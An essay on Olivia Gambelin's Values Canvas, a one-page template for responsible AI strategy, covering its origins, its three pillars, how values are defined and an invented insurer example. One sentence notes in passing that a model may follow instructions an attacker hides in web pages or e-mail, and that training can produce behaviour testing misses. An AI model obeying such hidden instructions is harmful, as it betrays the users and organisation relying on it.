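# Olivia Gambelin's Values Canvas for responsible AI

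## What the Values Canvas is and what it draws on

The Values Canvas is a one-page management template for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. Olivia Gambelin, an AI ethicist and consultant, introduced it in *Responsible AI* (2024), a strategy book for business leaders. The page is a grid of nine boxes, grouped into three "pillars": people, process and technology. Each box, or element, represents a need that an organisation has to meet before its values can affect its AI. Under people, for example, staff need training in the values, a reason to act on them and a habit of talking about them. Users fill each box with the measures the organisation has or plans for meeting that need, so an empty box shows a need it has not yet addressed.

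Many companies publish similar lists of AI principles, with privacy, fairness and transparency near the top. These lists give an engineer or a buyer little help with an actual decision. Gambelin says her clients kept asking where to start and what they were missing. In the podcast interview *Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2024), she says she wrote her book to answer those questions for the executive who has to do something about AI and is "excited and slightly scared". She expects specialists in responsible AI to find it a tidy arrangement of what they already know.

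Gambelin began university in physics and moved to philosophy after a course in logic, she told Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast Pondering AI, in the early 2025 episode *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin*. She founded Ethical Intelligence, which *Meet Olivia*, the biography on her website, describes as the world's largest network of responsible AI practitioners. A bookseller describes it in an author note as an AI ethics advisory firm. According to the biography, she has clients from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, is a founding member of the editorial board of the journal *AI and Ethics*, and splits the year between San Francisco and Brussels. Most published material on the canvas comes from Gambelin or her publisher, Kogan Page, and both have a financial interest in selling her book.

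The canvas takes up chapters 6 to 9 of the fourteen in *Responsible AI*, according to the contents list on Kogan Page's website. Chapter 6 presents the tool, and the next three chapters cover one pillar each. The opening chapters cover finding and defining values and deciding whether to use them against risk or for innovation. The order matters because an organisation that hasn't done this work has nothing to put into practice with the canvas.

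### The model: the Business Model Canvas

The influence Gambelin names is the Business Model Canvas, a planning chart so common among start-up founders that, she joked to Nevala, it materialises the moment anyone thinks of starting a company. Its creators, Osterwalder and Pigneur (2009), in *Business Model Generation*, define a business model as the rationale of how an organisation "creates, delivers, and captures value", and divide it into nine blocks:

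- *Customer segments* are the groups a firm serves, and *value propositions* are the products and services that solve their problems.
- *Channels* bring the offer to those customers, and *customer relationships* are the ties the firm keeps with each segment.
- *Revenue streams* come from offers that succeed.
- *Key resources*, *key activities* and *key partnerships* are what the firm needs in order to produce the offer.
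- The *cost structure* follows from everything else.

The chart grew out of Alexander Osterwalder's doctoral thesis at the University of Lausanne, which Yves Pigneur supervised. In the thesis, Osterwalder called it the "business model ontology". In *Seeing Business Differently* (2015), an interview for the business school association AACSB, he explained that he and Pigneur dropped the word "ontology" to avoid scaring businesspeople away. He also admitted that they had underestimated the value of the visual form. He found that people who put sticky notes on a shared chart talk to each other differently from managers in a long meeting, and come to see the company as a whole.

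Gambelin kept the Business Model Canvas's nine boxes, its plain vocabulary and its use of the page as a map of strengths, weaknesses and gaps. She also kept some of the wording used to describe it. UBC's *Business Canvas Model* gives a stock description of the older chart as a "strategic management template for developing new or documenting existing business models". Gambelin's download page, *Values Canvas*, describes hers as a "holistic management template" that a company can use to develop its responsible AI strategy and document its existing ethics work.

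The boxes relate to each other differently, though. In Osterwalder and Pigneur's canvas, a firm that changes its customer segments will probably have to change its channels, and its revenue and costs will change as a result. Two of the nine blocks cover revenue and costs, so a completed page allows a rough test of the model, which fails if costs exceed revenue. Gambelin's elements are needs, and one solution may meet several of them, but her canvas has no comparable test. A manager can see from a completed Values Canvas that every need has a measure meant to meet it, but has to look elsewhere to learn whether the measures work.

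The two canvases also share a practical weakness. According to Strategyzer's *The Business Model Canvas*, the official page for the original, most teams "fill it in once, and stop". Strategyzer has a motive to say this because it sells a subscription to follow-up exercises, but it would be odd for the makers of a canvas to volunteer this if it were untrue.

Like the Values Canvas, ADAPT Centre's *The Ethics Canvas* adapts Osterwalder's chart to ethics. A team uses it to work through the possible effects of a product or service, pick the four most important ethical impacts and look for changes in design or organisation that would deal with them. Users of the Data Ethics Canvas, which appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, also examine a single project and consider, among other things, who could suffer from it. The Values Canvas covers the whole organisation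 and starts from its own values and measures, whereas the other two start from a particular product or project.

The Values Canvas also resembles two other approaches, though this does not establish that it draws on them. Managers have long divided the work of organisational change into people, process and technology. Value sensitive design, an academic approach to building technology, also has practitioners turn values into working definitions and look beyond the technology for solutions, as Northeastern University's *VSD in Practice* explains. But value sensitive design draws out the values of stakeholders, meaning the people a technology affects, according to Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), while Gambelin's method has the organisation choose the values.

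### Why three pillars

*The Three Pillars of Responsible AI*, an edited extract from the book published by Kogan Page, gives Gambelin's reasons for devoting two of the three pillars to something other than technology. She argues that the ethical problems that make headlines have less visible causes, mostly poor management of people and poor operational processes. A company that goes straight to technical fixes therefore treats only symptoms. It may see a few good results, but at worst it spends its money on an initiative that changes nothing, because nobody has the training to carry out the technical decisions and no process exists to spread them. Each pillar has a guiding question.

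| Pillar | Guiding question | What Gambelin places under it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Who is building your AI? | Training, incentives, the ability to recognise ethical problems, an open company culture |
| Process | How is the AI being built? | Governance: workflows, policies and checkpoints for decisions |
| Technology | What AI are you building? | Data practices, current techniques, tools for responsible development |

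The questions on the download page cover using AI as well as building it, which fits a change Gambelin described to Byford. Before generative AI spread, she worked mainly on how companies design and develop systems. Afterwards, clients wanted to know how to use systems that others had made, and she came to think that how a system is used often matters more than the technology.

The extract's rule for such cases is that an organisation must hold all its AI to the same ethical standard, whether it sells the system, buys it or customises it for internal use, because it will have to answer for the consequences. The rule is hard to follow because a buyer cannot inspect a supplier's training courses or data labelling, but a buyer can ask questions and decline to buy. Gambelin told Nevala she had heard of a company that had nearly settled on a software vendor, but chose another after the vendor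 refused to share its responsible AI policy on grounds of confidentiality.

Some kinds of failure fit the iceberg argument closely. Western University's *Whose Values* reports that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against OpenAI argued that the company had put engagement and market dominance ahead of users' mental health and safety by making its chatbot humanlike. If the allegation is correct, the fault lay in the company's aim, and better engineering toward that aim would have made matters worse. Biased data is a less obvious case. In William Blair's *Can AI Be Ethical*, an interview from before the book came out, Gambelin argued that companies can no longer plead ignorance of bias in data labelling, because people in the field know about it and know to check for it. If a company doesn't check and its model turns out skewed, a failure of process lies behind the technical fault.

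Other failures are technical at root. A language model can state falsehoods fluently even when its developers were conscientious and well organised. A model that reads web pages or e-mail may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. Training can also produce unintended behaviour that testing does not reveal. Trained staff and sound checkpoints help an organisation notice such faults and keep the system away from work where they would do damage, but they do not remove the faults. A defender of the argument could reply that releasing a system with known faults is a management decision. That is true, but it would make every failure a management failure, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide where to spend money.

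In the Pondering AI interview, Gambelin says that "9 times out of 10" the difficulties with AI come down to people and processes, and only very rarely to model architecture, though she allows for outliers. The figure is a consultant's impression rather than a count, and much of her recent work is with companies adopting AI. A laboratory that trains new models would probably have a different mix of problems. Still, the argument for the pillars only requires that a good share of failures begin in management, which seems hard to dispute. The warning against starting with technical work is better advice for a bank that buys a chatbot than for the company that trained it.

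### Responsible AI and AI ethics

Gambelin distinguishes responsible AI from AI ethics, though many people treat them as the same thing. She told Byford that responsible AI is good business practice, which means getting models into production and getting staff to adopt them without wrecking workflows or wasting money. It covers AI governance, risk, safety and ethics. AI ethics is the narrower discipline of working with particular principles, such as fairness or privacy, and with human values, such as empathy and curiosity. The law sets only a minimum standard for both. In her view, every company that uses AI needs responsible AI and can practise it "without ever touching ethics". Not every company will take up AI ethics, but she believes those that do gain an advantage in the long run.

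She told William Blair that this division is commonly accepted. Byford, who has interviewed people in the field for years, sees it the other way round, with AI ethics as the whole, and suspects that "responsible AI" caught on because businesses dislike the word "ethics". Gambelin agreed that they dislike it, but also gave a practical reason for her usage. When a client is stuck on a moral dilemma, she can set it aside, put ordinary business practices in place and return to the dilemma once the company is able to act on an answer. The risk is that the company never returns to it. The Values Canvas involves both terms, since its boxes hold training, policies and tools, which are responsible AI in her sense, while the values those measures serve belong to AI ethics.

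### Value alignment as human direction

"Value alignment" also has more than one meaning. AI safety researchers generally use it to mean the technical problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Nevala raised another common meaning with Gambelin, the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements, and contrasted it with Gambelin's view that ethics consists of people using their values to direct how they develop and use technology. Gambelin accepted this summary. She places values alongside business objectives and uses "alignment" to mean bringing staff and procedures into line with both.

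The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li shares this outlook, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) quotes her in its headline, *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*. The organisational sense of the term also appears in public policy. SSHRC's *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, a Canadian policy brief, includes a proposal that government departments publish "value scorecards" with metrics and targets for the systems they run.

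The position is most convincing where AI really is a tool. An organisation can direct a system only as far as the system does what its builders intended, and the safety researchers are trying to ensure that it does. The more a system acts on its own over long tasks, the more depends on their success, which good policies in a canvas cannot replace.

By the time of the Pondering AI interview, Gambelin had begun to doubt part of her own programme. She said that designers who try to make AI reflect a human value tend to capture only its surface. For example, a system that recommends random subjects is curious only in a superficial sense. Human curiosity also involves confidence under uncertainty, willingness to take risks and a desire to know more, and it may focus deeply on one subject or extend to many. She was therefore asking instead what kind of system would make its users curious. She had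 no answer yet, and said the research would go into her next book.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also distinguishes machine curiosity from human curiosity but reaches a different conclusion. A machine could work out that some information proves valuable for reasons nobody foresaw, and then seek out such information without feeling anything. If so, Gambelin is right that the machine would lack curiosity as people know it, but its discoveries would not necessarily be shallow.

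The issue titles of Olivia Gambelin's newsletter, *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, reflect the new interest. They covered curiosity and imagination in autumn 2024, wellbeing in February 2025, and the use of language models to deepen education in May 2025. The motto on her home page commends technology that "helps us embrace the nature of being human". Two later podcasts, both undated, suggest a change of emphasis more than a finished theory. SOUR's *Olivia Gambelin, AI Strategist* is billed as a discussion of human-centric design and "value-based innovation". In Watson-Howland's *Olivia Gambelin*, she complains that Silicon Valley has gone stale and now iterates instead of innovating as it once did.

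None of the canvas's three guiding questions is about how a system affects its users' character. An organisation that wanted to use the canvas to explore that question, which Gambelin took up later, would first have to include something like its users' curiosity among the values it chooses.

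## Choosing and defining the values

Before an organisation can add curiosity to its values, or even privacy, someone needs the authority to decide what those values are.

### Who leads the work

Gambelin told Byford that whoever owns a company's AI strategy should also own its responsible AI strategy. In a company without an ethics team, that is usually a technical head, such as a chief AI officer, a chief technology officer or a head of data. Everyone else has a part too, from marketing to quality assurance. Gambelin thinks responsible AI is difficult because involving everyone amounts to change management across the entire business.

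Giving both jobs to one person creates a conflict of interest. The head of AI is normally responsible for getting AI into use, so when a value would delay a launch, the owner of the strategy has to decide against their own targets.

An external consultant could help with that. Gambelin told Byford that consultants are neutral, because they aren't after a promotion, a bigger team or more budget, and that they have seen similar problems in many companies and markets. She sells this service herself, and says in AI Data Analytics Network's *CEO Olivia Gambelin's Interview About Her Journey and Insights in Responsible AI* that she now does consulting and advisory work under her own name. But a consultant with a contract to renew has reason to find more work and to avoid upsetting the executive who pays. The argument from experience is stronger, because an employee doing this for the first time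 can't know which mistakes are common.

Gambelin says small firms can change faster because training 20 employees is far easier than training 2,000 or 20,000. But they often can't afford an ethics team or even one dedicated post, and they may not be able to afford an experienced consultant either. The founder will probably own the strategy, and the people who build the product will also define the values. A large firm can pay for specialists but has to get departments that do different work to agree.

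The owner shouldn't choose the values alone. In Hive Mind's *The Responsible AI Roadmap for CSOs*, a guide for civil society organisations, the governance consultant Ayşegül Güzel adapts a method from Gambelin's book and adds advice on running the sessions. She wants leaders to take part because they can commit the organisation, and frontline staff because they know how AI affects daily work. She also wants administrative staff, who are often the first to adopt AI tools, and where possible the people the organisation serves. Participants think alone before they talk, so that the loudest people don't steer the group, and someone records dissent as well as agreement. *Creating Your CSO's Responsible AI Principles*, an introduction to the guide from Hive Mind, warns that a single one-hour meeting produces documents that "gather dust". It recommends preparation, at least one 90-minute session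 and time afterwards to refine the results.

### Selecting the values

In *Check Your Ethics (To Your Business Outcomes)*, an article about a livestream she took part in before the book came out, Gambelin looks for candidate values in the law, industry standards and the values the company already professes. A hospital supplier, for instance, has to take account of medical ethics. The core values are those that appear in all three sources.

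Güzel's version of the book's method, the "Foundational Value Finder", scores this overlap. A team first collects candidate values from published AI frameworks, regulation, its organisation's stated values and its staff's worries, and will probably end up with 12 to 20. It then asks whether each one matters to regulators, to the "ecosystem" of funders, partners and communities, and to the organisation itself. A value that matters to all three is primary, one that matters to two is secondary and one that matters to only one is tertiary. Hive Mind recommends three to seven primary values.

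The lower tiers can help a company decide what to do when its values conflict. In *Check Your Ethics (To Your Business Outcomes)*, Gambelin uses the term "moral overload" for being stuck between conflicting values, such as privacy and transparency, and recommends letting the secondary values guide the decision. In an invented example, a bank refuses a woman a loan partly because of her husband's debts, which she doesn't know about. Telling her the reason would be transparent but would violate his privacy. If the bank's secondary values include helping customers to manage their money, it could tell her how to improve her own chances of getting a loan without mentioning his debts.

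The scoring has two weaknesses. A value that regulators insist on, but nobody else cares about, gets one tick and lands in the bottom tier, though the organisation still has to obey the law. Gambelin treats the law as a minimum, so legal duties are better kept out of the ranking. The scoring also favours values that every company already has. Privacy will get three ticks almost anywhere, while curiosity, which no regulator demands, can get two at most and so can never be primary, however much the organisation prizes it. Güzel does allow that a tertiary value may still matter to a particular organisation, and an organisation that hopes its values will set it apart should take this into account.

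Gambelin conceded to Byford that a company can also choose values, or definitions of them, that don't suit its product, its market or the society it serves. She thinks this is much less likely if the company tests its choices internally and externally. She considers it a worse mistake to skip the exercise because "we're good people". She told AI Data Analytics Network that some companies also skip it by postponing all responsible AI work to wait for instructions from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

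Gambelin's comments to William Blair about product design suggest how the external test could work. She argued that a start-up writing software for nurse practitioners has to talk to them, because designing the software doesn't make anyone an expert in the profession. The same start-up could show nurse practitioners a draft value together with a real design decision, and ask what they would expect the company to do. Internally, a team could apply the draft values to past decisions. If none of those decisions would have changed, the values are either already in force or too vague to matter, and the team would benefit from finding out which.

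Gambelin's example of feedback that came too late is Facebook's Like button. She says the company had no way to use research on the button's effects to improve its design. When Instagram later tested hiding the number of likes, engagement fell, and by then the feature was too ingrained to remove easily. She also says that suicide rates doubled or tripled in the year after the button appeared and that researchers traced the rise to it. This is wrong, as the American suicide rate rose by only a few per cent, but her point that the button became hard to remove doesn't depend on the figure.

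### Writing a definition that people can use

On Pondering AI, Gambelin gives "privacy: we don't steal your data" as an example of a bad definition. She guesses that it covers perhaps 5% of the cases a company will meet. Her quick check is whether someone could proudly shout the sentence from a rooftop, which would make it a proclamation. The privacy example rules out something hardly anyone at the company would propose, and it doesn't help with the choices staff actually face, such as how long to keep chat transcripts or whether a supplier may train a model on them. A speaker in the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* makes the same complaint about value words in general. Two people may have entirely different ideas of freedom, and the word alone doesn't indicate how or when it applies.

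A definition is usable if people can consult it in many different situations. Güzel has teams write down what the value means in their own work, why it matters, a case that would test it, and the criteria for judging whether they have honoured it. One of her examples is Khan Academy, an education non-profit with the principle "Achieving Educational Goals". Its criteria require a clear educational goal that AI can help to achieve, a plan for measuring the effect, and a way to prevent other uses. These criteria can rule out a proposed feature, which the principle's name alone could almost never do. Later policies set out how a team should meet them.

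Gambelin recommends a layered definition, especially for larger companies. The company writes a root definition, each business unit adapts it to its own work, and each product team adapts it again. She uses privacy as her example but doesn't write out the definitions. The definitions below are for an invented bank.

| Layer | Definition of privacy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Company | We use customers' data only for purposes they know about, keep it no longer than those purposes require, and show it to them on request. |
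| Business unit: customer service | Staff open only the records they need for the query in hand, and never paste them into an AI tool that the bank has not approved. |
| Product: chat assistant in the banking app | The assistant reads a customer's transactions only to answer that customer's questions. We delete each conversation after 30 days. |

Gambelin also wants definitions to be living, meaning that the company revises them when they fail to cover a case, cause harm or don't produce the results it wanted. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant for help with a budget. The assistant finds payments to a fertility clinic and suggests a savings account for the baby. The customer is appalled, but the bank has kept to all three definitions, because it used data the customer knew about to answer the customer's own question. The definitions cover the data the bank holds but not the conclusions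 a model draws from it.

The product team could fix the assistant by barring it from mentioning health or family unless the customer does so first, but the marketing department might have a model that makes the same inference. The bank would do better to amend the root definition so that anything it infers about customers counts as their data. Every unit would then have to check its own layer against the new wording.

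A definition can also do harm. Another customer complains that the assistant gave bad overdraft advice two months ago, and the bank can't investigate because it deleted the conversation after 30 days. Here only the product layer needs to change. The bank could keep conversations for as long as customers have a right to complain, restrict who may read them and let customers delete them sooner.

In *Check Your Ethics (To Your Business Outcomes)*, Gambelin recommends checking the whole ethical framework at least once a year. A year is a long time for a product with many users, so a serious complaint should also trigger a review. Easy revision is risky, though, because a company will be most tempted to change a definition when it gets in the way of a profitable product, and "the results it wanted" is vague enough to excuse that. Recording the case behind each change and having someone outside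 the product team approve it would help. Nevala compared such records to case law, in which past judgments show how a statute applies.

Living definitions also help companies that, in Gambelin's view, never start because they believe they have to be completely right from the outset. If they expect to revise a definition, the first version only has to be good enough to use.

The clearest sign that a definition has failed is that colleagues explain it differently. Gambelin told Nevala that she has often met teams who insist that their values matter to them, but when she asks how a value works in practice, everyone gives a different answer and they look at each other in surprise. Some variation is healthy in a company with layered definitions, since customer service and engineering protect privacy in different ways. It becomes a problem when two people on the same product disagree, or when nobody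 can connect their own explanation to the root definition.

### Protecting and aligning

Once an organisation has defined a value, it has to decide how to act on it. It can protect the value by preventing violations, or align with it by designing something that furthers it. In Gambelin's privacy example, a team protecting privacy asks how user data might leak and tries to prevent that, while a team aligning with privacy asks how to design for it and may arrive at a new idea of what privacy means to its users.

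Her fullest example, on Pondering AI, is a banking app and the value of human agency. A team that wants to protect agency tries to keep customers in control of their money and data, so it restricts where information can go within the app and how the app shares it. If the team then asks how the app could increase customers' agency, it starts to think of new features. Gambelin suggests a system of nudges that customers control, through which they could discuss their finances almost as if with another person. They would have a financial adviser in the app, and their data would stay inside it. She doesn't name a bank that has built this, so the example shows how the question changes people's thinking but isn't evidence of a commercial result.

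The example also shows why protection usually comes first. An adviser of this kind needs the data that the team has just restricted, and a bank couldn't build one safely before settling where that data may go. Gambelin compares risk work to plugging the holes in a leaking tank before filling it further. She says a company that goes straight to innovation will probably miss some regulation, and its designers will keep wondering whether they should be doing what they are doing. This advice deserves some weight because it runs against her own specialism. She told AI Data Analytics Network that she works mainly on innovation and leaves compliance to others, so her clients need someone else to handle it.

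Protection must continue after the team adds the new feature. Byford had pointed out to her that designers can use nudging to manipulate people, and a bank could easily use its nudges to sell loans. The feature would then reduce the agency it was meant to increase. The customer's control over the nudges prevents this, so the team has to protect that control as well.

An organisation makes this choice separately for each value. Gambelin told Byford that her book has a framework for doing so, which shows where to put more time and resources without ruling out either use. Industry also affects the choice. Her clients in finance, health and media mostly ask what they are missing and whether they comply with the law, while those in creative or lightly regulated fields want to turn a value such as privacy into a competitive advantage. But industry alone can't determine the choice for each value.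 A bank might concentrate on protecting privacy, because it can't undo a leak, and experiment more freely with agency, because it can withdraw a feature that customers dislike.

Companies that only protect face a different problem from those that only innovate. Nevala observed that responsible AI programmes focused purely on risk can shrink to checklists, and Gambelin finds that people in such companies come to see ethics as a blocker. In the banking app, such a team would lock down the customer's data and never ask what the customer might want to do with it.

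## Filling in the nine elements

Once a team has defined its values and decided how to use them, it needs to know what AI the organisation has before it fills in the canvas. On Professor Kevin Werbach's podcast The Road to Accountable AI in May 2024, Olivia Gambelin advised taking an inventory of systems before using the canvas. This order makes sense because nobody can write a policy for a system they don't know about. A thorough inventory includes tools that staff have adopted on their own and AI features that suppliers have added to ordinary office software.

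A list of products is more useful if it also says what each one is used for, because the same chatbot may write birthday messages in one department and answer complaints in another. An entry might read "drafts replies to complaints, which staff edit before sending". NIST, the American standards agency, suggests that organisations define and document a system's task, purpose and minimum functionality, and consider whether something other than AI would do the job.

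On Pondering AI, Gambelin names the three people elements (educate, motivate and communicate) but doesn't go through the other six. Kogan Page's extract from her book describes what the process and technology pillars have to provide, but without the box headings. The needs in the extract match the headings only loosely. Under people, for instance, it lists training, incentives and the ability to spot ethical problems, and only the first two correspond to named elements. The extract is a fair guide to what belongs under process and technology, but the template's printed headings are a better guide for a team filling it in.

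### Educate, motivate and communicate

The educate box is for training that helps people understand the values and what they mean in their company. A typical entry is a yearly course for engineers or a quarterly workshop. Companies tend to judge a course by how many people finish it, but everyone can finish a course without learning to apply the values. Suppose a course on fairness explains discrimination law and ends with a quiz. A recruiter who passes the quiz may still not notice that a screening tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, many of whom took time off to raise children. A better test is to give staff a real case from their own work and see whether they spot the problem.

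People also need a reason to use their training, which the motivate element covers. Gambelin told Nevala that busy staff will ignore a cumbersome framework unless something moves them to use it. She therefore wants a company's KPIs, the targets by which it judges performance, to reflect its values. In the William Blair interview, she similarly complained that people in boardrooms look for short-term growth and that often nobody there treats long-term impact as a measure of success.

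If a company puts an annual ethics award in this box but pays its recruiters a monthly bonus for every post they fill, most recruiters will follow the bonus. New targets can also backfire, because staff will stop reporting problems if managers reward teams for reporting few, and will report trivia if managers reward them for reporting many. Rewarding people for fixing problems is safer, though someone still has to check the fixes.

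The "communicate" element concerns whether people talk to each other about the values. Gambelin has sat with teams in which one person had spent six months looking for a solution that a colleague had had for a year. A shared log of problems and fixes or a regular slot in team meetings could fill this box. A monthly message from the chief executive wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't help those two colleagues find each other. To check whether the element is working, the team can ask if anyone has recently reused another team's fix.

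### Process and technology

According to the extract, the process elements should include workflows, policies and checkpoints. A policy is a rule, and a workflow builds that rule into the order in which people work. At a checkpoint, work stops until someone approves it. For the recruiter's screening tool, a policy might require a person to read every application the tool rejects. The workflow would put those applications in a recruiter's queue. At the checkpoint, the company would have to wait until someone had tested the tool on old applications before using it for a new kind of job.

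All of this can be in place and still achieve nothing. For example, a recruiter with half an hour to review 300 applications can give each one only six seconds. A checkpoint that has never delayed a project is harder to judge, because every project may have been sound, or the person in charge may have no real power to refuse. It helps to ask that person what result would make them say no.

Under technology, according to the extract, a company needs AI and data practices that match its values, up-to-date knowledge of responsible AI techniques, and suitable tools. A company that builds its own models might record its rules for labelling data, a monthly session on new testing methods, and software that compares error rates between groups of people. A company that buys AI has much less control over this, so many of its entries will be requests it has made to suppliers. In her conversation with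 Byford, Gambelin counts demanding better technology from vendors as part of responsible AI. Suppliers' answers need careful reading, because a supplier that truthfully says it tested for bias may have tested on people who differ from the buyer's customers.

Tools are probably the easiest entries to make, because software is easy to identify from its name and purchase records. But a monitoring dashboard that nobody uses doesn't meet any need, and neither does a subscription to a research digest that hasn't led to a change in any test.

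Some measures involve people outside the company. In August 2024 Gambelin published a newsletter post called *Seeking Domain Feedback for AI Alignment: A Values Canvas Case Study*, and a week later another about bringing the canvas's use cases to life. Domain feedback is advice from people who know the field, such as the nurse practitioners in her earlier example. NIST suggests working with such experts to consider purposes the designers didn't anticipate. Nurses might know, for instance, that busy colleagues will also use a note-taking tool to draft referrals.

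The company could make an entry on the canvas just by interviewing a few nurses before launch. For the measure to work, though, the nurses' comments have to keep reaching someone who can change the product, and the company should be able to identify changes it made in response.

### From the map to next quarter's budget

Once the inventory is ready, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write each existing measure in the box or boxes whose need it serves. The *Values Canvas* is a record as well as a plan, and a company may already have a complaints procedure or a security course that it could extend to AI.
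2. Mark the gaps, including boxes whose contents nobody uses.
3. Choose solutions for the gaps that matter most.
4. Give each solution an owner and a share of the next quarter's budget.

Gambelin told Nevala that, in the last step, a company that finds about half the canvas missing knows where to direct its money and people in the coming quarter.

Teams can most easily deceive themselves in the second step, because the people who fill in the canvas often run the measures they are recording. One safeguard is to write next to each measure the last decision it changed. If nobody can name such a decision, the team should mark the box as a gap until somebody can.

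A sensible gap to fill first is one that keeps existing measures from working, since the extract puts no pillar above the others and describes each as building on the rest. For example, a testing tool is of no use if nobody has to look at its results before a launch. A company in that position needs a checkpoint more than another course, even if its people boxes are emptier. According to Kogan Page's contents list, the book follows its chapters on the three pillars with one on the phases of responsible AI adoption and how an organisation can tell where it stands.

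One solution can fill several elements. Gambelin's example is a fairness workshop. It trains the team, which covers educate, and rewards people who find new ways to reduce bias, which covers motivate. The company holds it every quarter and spends half of each session on what people have been doing, which covers communicate. She expects smaller companies to rely on combined solutions like this, while larger ones can run a separate solution for each element.

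Relying on one workshop to fill three boxes is risky. If a manager cancels it in a busy quarter, all three will be empty in practice, but the canvas will still show them as full. The reward also comes only four times a year, so it can do little to offset a target that staff face every day.

### Fitting a solution to the way a company decides

When Nevala asked which tools matter most, Gambelin said it depends on the company's culture and how people there already make decisions. In some companies a training course matters most, and in others a framework hosted on governance software does. In her experience, smaller companies lean towards education and larger ones towards frameworks and software, which work better at scale.

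Gambelin's example of a bad fit is a company with bottom-up decision-making, where teams are used to making ethical judgements themselves and management then brings in a rigid, mandatory framework. She predicts frustration, friction and poor adoption until the framework falls out of use. Her prediction makes sense, because an engineer who used to settle a question in an afternoon now has to fill in a form and wait for someone who knows less about the case. Before long, engineers will decide as they always did and complete the form afterwards, so the forms won't influence their decisions.

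The opposite mismatch is just as likely. In a company where every decision goes up to a director, a workshop that encourages junior staff to use their judgement won't change much, because they have no authority to act on it. The company would do better to train the director, or to require the papers the director already receives to address fairness.

In *Check Your Ethics (To Your Business Outcomes)*, Gambelin distinguishes two kinds of framework that help with this choice. An action-based framework applies to a specific decision and works like another item on the team's checklist. Teams adopt it easily, especially if it follows their existing policies and workflows. Leaders and executives more often use a decision-based framework, which takes more training because they have to assess a situation against the organisation's values. In a bottom-up company, though, the people who face unclear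 situations are spread across the teams, so they would need the fuller training too.

Gambelin says a company can sometimes add a step to a tool it already has instead of adopting a new one. This is probably the most useful advice for a firm with little money. A software team that already reviews every change before release can add a privacy question to that review, so nobody has to remember a new meeting or password.

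Fitting a solution to the company's culture can also become an excuse for keeping bad habits. If a sales director habitually overrules everyone who wants to delay a launch, that is how the company decides, and a solution designed to suit that habit would never stop a launch. In the extract, Gambelin treats an open, supportive culture as the most important thing under people, so she can't mean that companies should leave every habit alone. A reasonable reading is that the existing culture should shape the form a solution takes, but someone must still have the power to say no.

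### An invented example: an insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer with 200 employees has bought an AI assistant for claims. It reads and summarises each claim, then recommends paying at once or referring it for investigation. A claims handler then decides. The insurer has chosen fairness as a value and, for this product, defines it as treating similar claims alike, however well the claimant writes. Its first canvas has four full boxes and five empty ones. The labels under process and technology follow the needs in the extract.

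| Pillar | Need | What the insurer has at the start |
|---|---|---|
| People | Educate | An online course on fairness for claims staff |
| People | Motivate | Nothing |
| People | Communicate | Nothing |
| Process | Policies | A rule that the assistant recommends and a handler decides |
| Process | Workflows | Nothing |
| Process | Checkpoints | Nothing |
| Technology | Data practices | Limits on the customer data that the assistant may read |
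| Technology | Current techniques | Nothing |
| Technology | Tools | A dashboard supplied with the assistant |

The insurer begins with a quarterly workshop like Gambelin's for the 60 people who work on claims. At two hours a session, it takes 480 hours of staff time a year, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job. Handlers bring claims on which they doubted the assistant, and the best idea for making the process fairer earns a bonus. This should fill both the motivate and communicate elements. But the insurer also judges handlers by how many claims they close each day, and questioning a recommendation takes time, so the bonus alone would not motivate them to do it. The head of claims therefore lowers the daily target.

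Three boxes remain: workflows, current techniques and checkpoints.

The head of claims owns the workflow. The insurer adds a step to its existing claims system that requires handlers who refer a claim for investigation to give a one-sentence reason in their own words. These reasons don't prove that handlers are thinking. If they agree with all 400 referrals the assistant recommends in a quarter, the assistant may have been right every time, or the handlers may have stopped checking. To find out, the head of claims adds 20 old and plainly sound claims to the queue, each with a false recommendation to investigate. If handlers refer most of them, the new step isn't working.

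A data analyst owns the techniques box and has to find a way to test the assistant for unfairness. The analyst can't rely on complaints because, as Gambelin acknowledged to William Blair, people often can't tell that a system has treated them badly when they see only their own experience of it. A claimant whose payment takes six weeks doesn't know that a neighbour with the same burst pipe was paid in two days.

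So the analyst takes 100 past claims from people who wrote in poor English and rewrites them fluently without changing the facts. The assistant then assesses both versions, several times each in case its answers vary. Suppose it typically recommends investigating 30 of the originals but only 18 of the rewritten claims. The facts are the same, so the wording accounts for the difference of 12. To show that it uses the technique, the insurer would keep a dated result for each new version of the assistant, with a note of what it did about the result.

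While preparing the test, the analyst also finds that the dashboard reports only how quickly handlers close claims, not how the assistant treats different groups of claimants. The insurer had counted the tools box as full from the start and now has to mark it as a gap, at least until the supplier adds the missing figures or the analyst builds a simple report.

The compliance officer owns the checkpoint. The head of claims, who promised the board that the assistant would save money, would be a poor choice. Before the supplier's next update, the officer sets a limit in writing. The new version doesn't go live if the wording of a claim changes the number of referrals by more than 5 in 100. The analyst repeats the test on the update and again finds a difference of 12, so the officer holds the update back and asks the supplier for a fix. The version already in use has the same fault, so handlers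 stop using its recommendations and decide for themselves which claims to investigate. The insurer loses some of the time it bought the assistant to save, and the officer's record of the decision is good evidence that the checkpoint works.

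## Results in use and objections to starting from values

The insurer example shows how a company could use the canvas, but there is little evidence from real companies. There appears to be no independent evaluation or published critique of the Values Canvas. The best-supported objections concern methods that start from values in general.

### What is known of its use

Gambelin uses the canvas in teaching as well as consulting. She told AI Data Analytics Network that she had based a workshop on it for the Responsible AI Summit, an industry conference, in September 2024. She planned to move participants from thinking about risk to thinking about innovation, and then to practical steps. On their page about her, the organisers promised that executives would learn to design their own responsible AI strategy and find the "impact points" where it could succeed. Nobody seems to have published an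 account of what the participants did afterwards.

In the same interview she described results from clients of Ethical Intelligence. Employees at some clients said they felt more confident in their work. Other clients saved time on governance, and one avoided a lawsuit by catching a fault in its data early. Gambelin credits these results to her firm's work in general, and the firm was already about five years old, so some of them may well predate the canvas. A client could document the time saved by publishing its governance hours before and after, but nobody can know whether the lawsuit would have happened.

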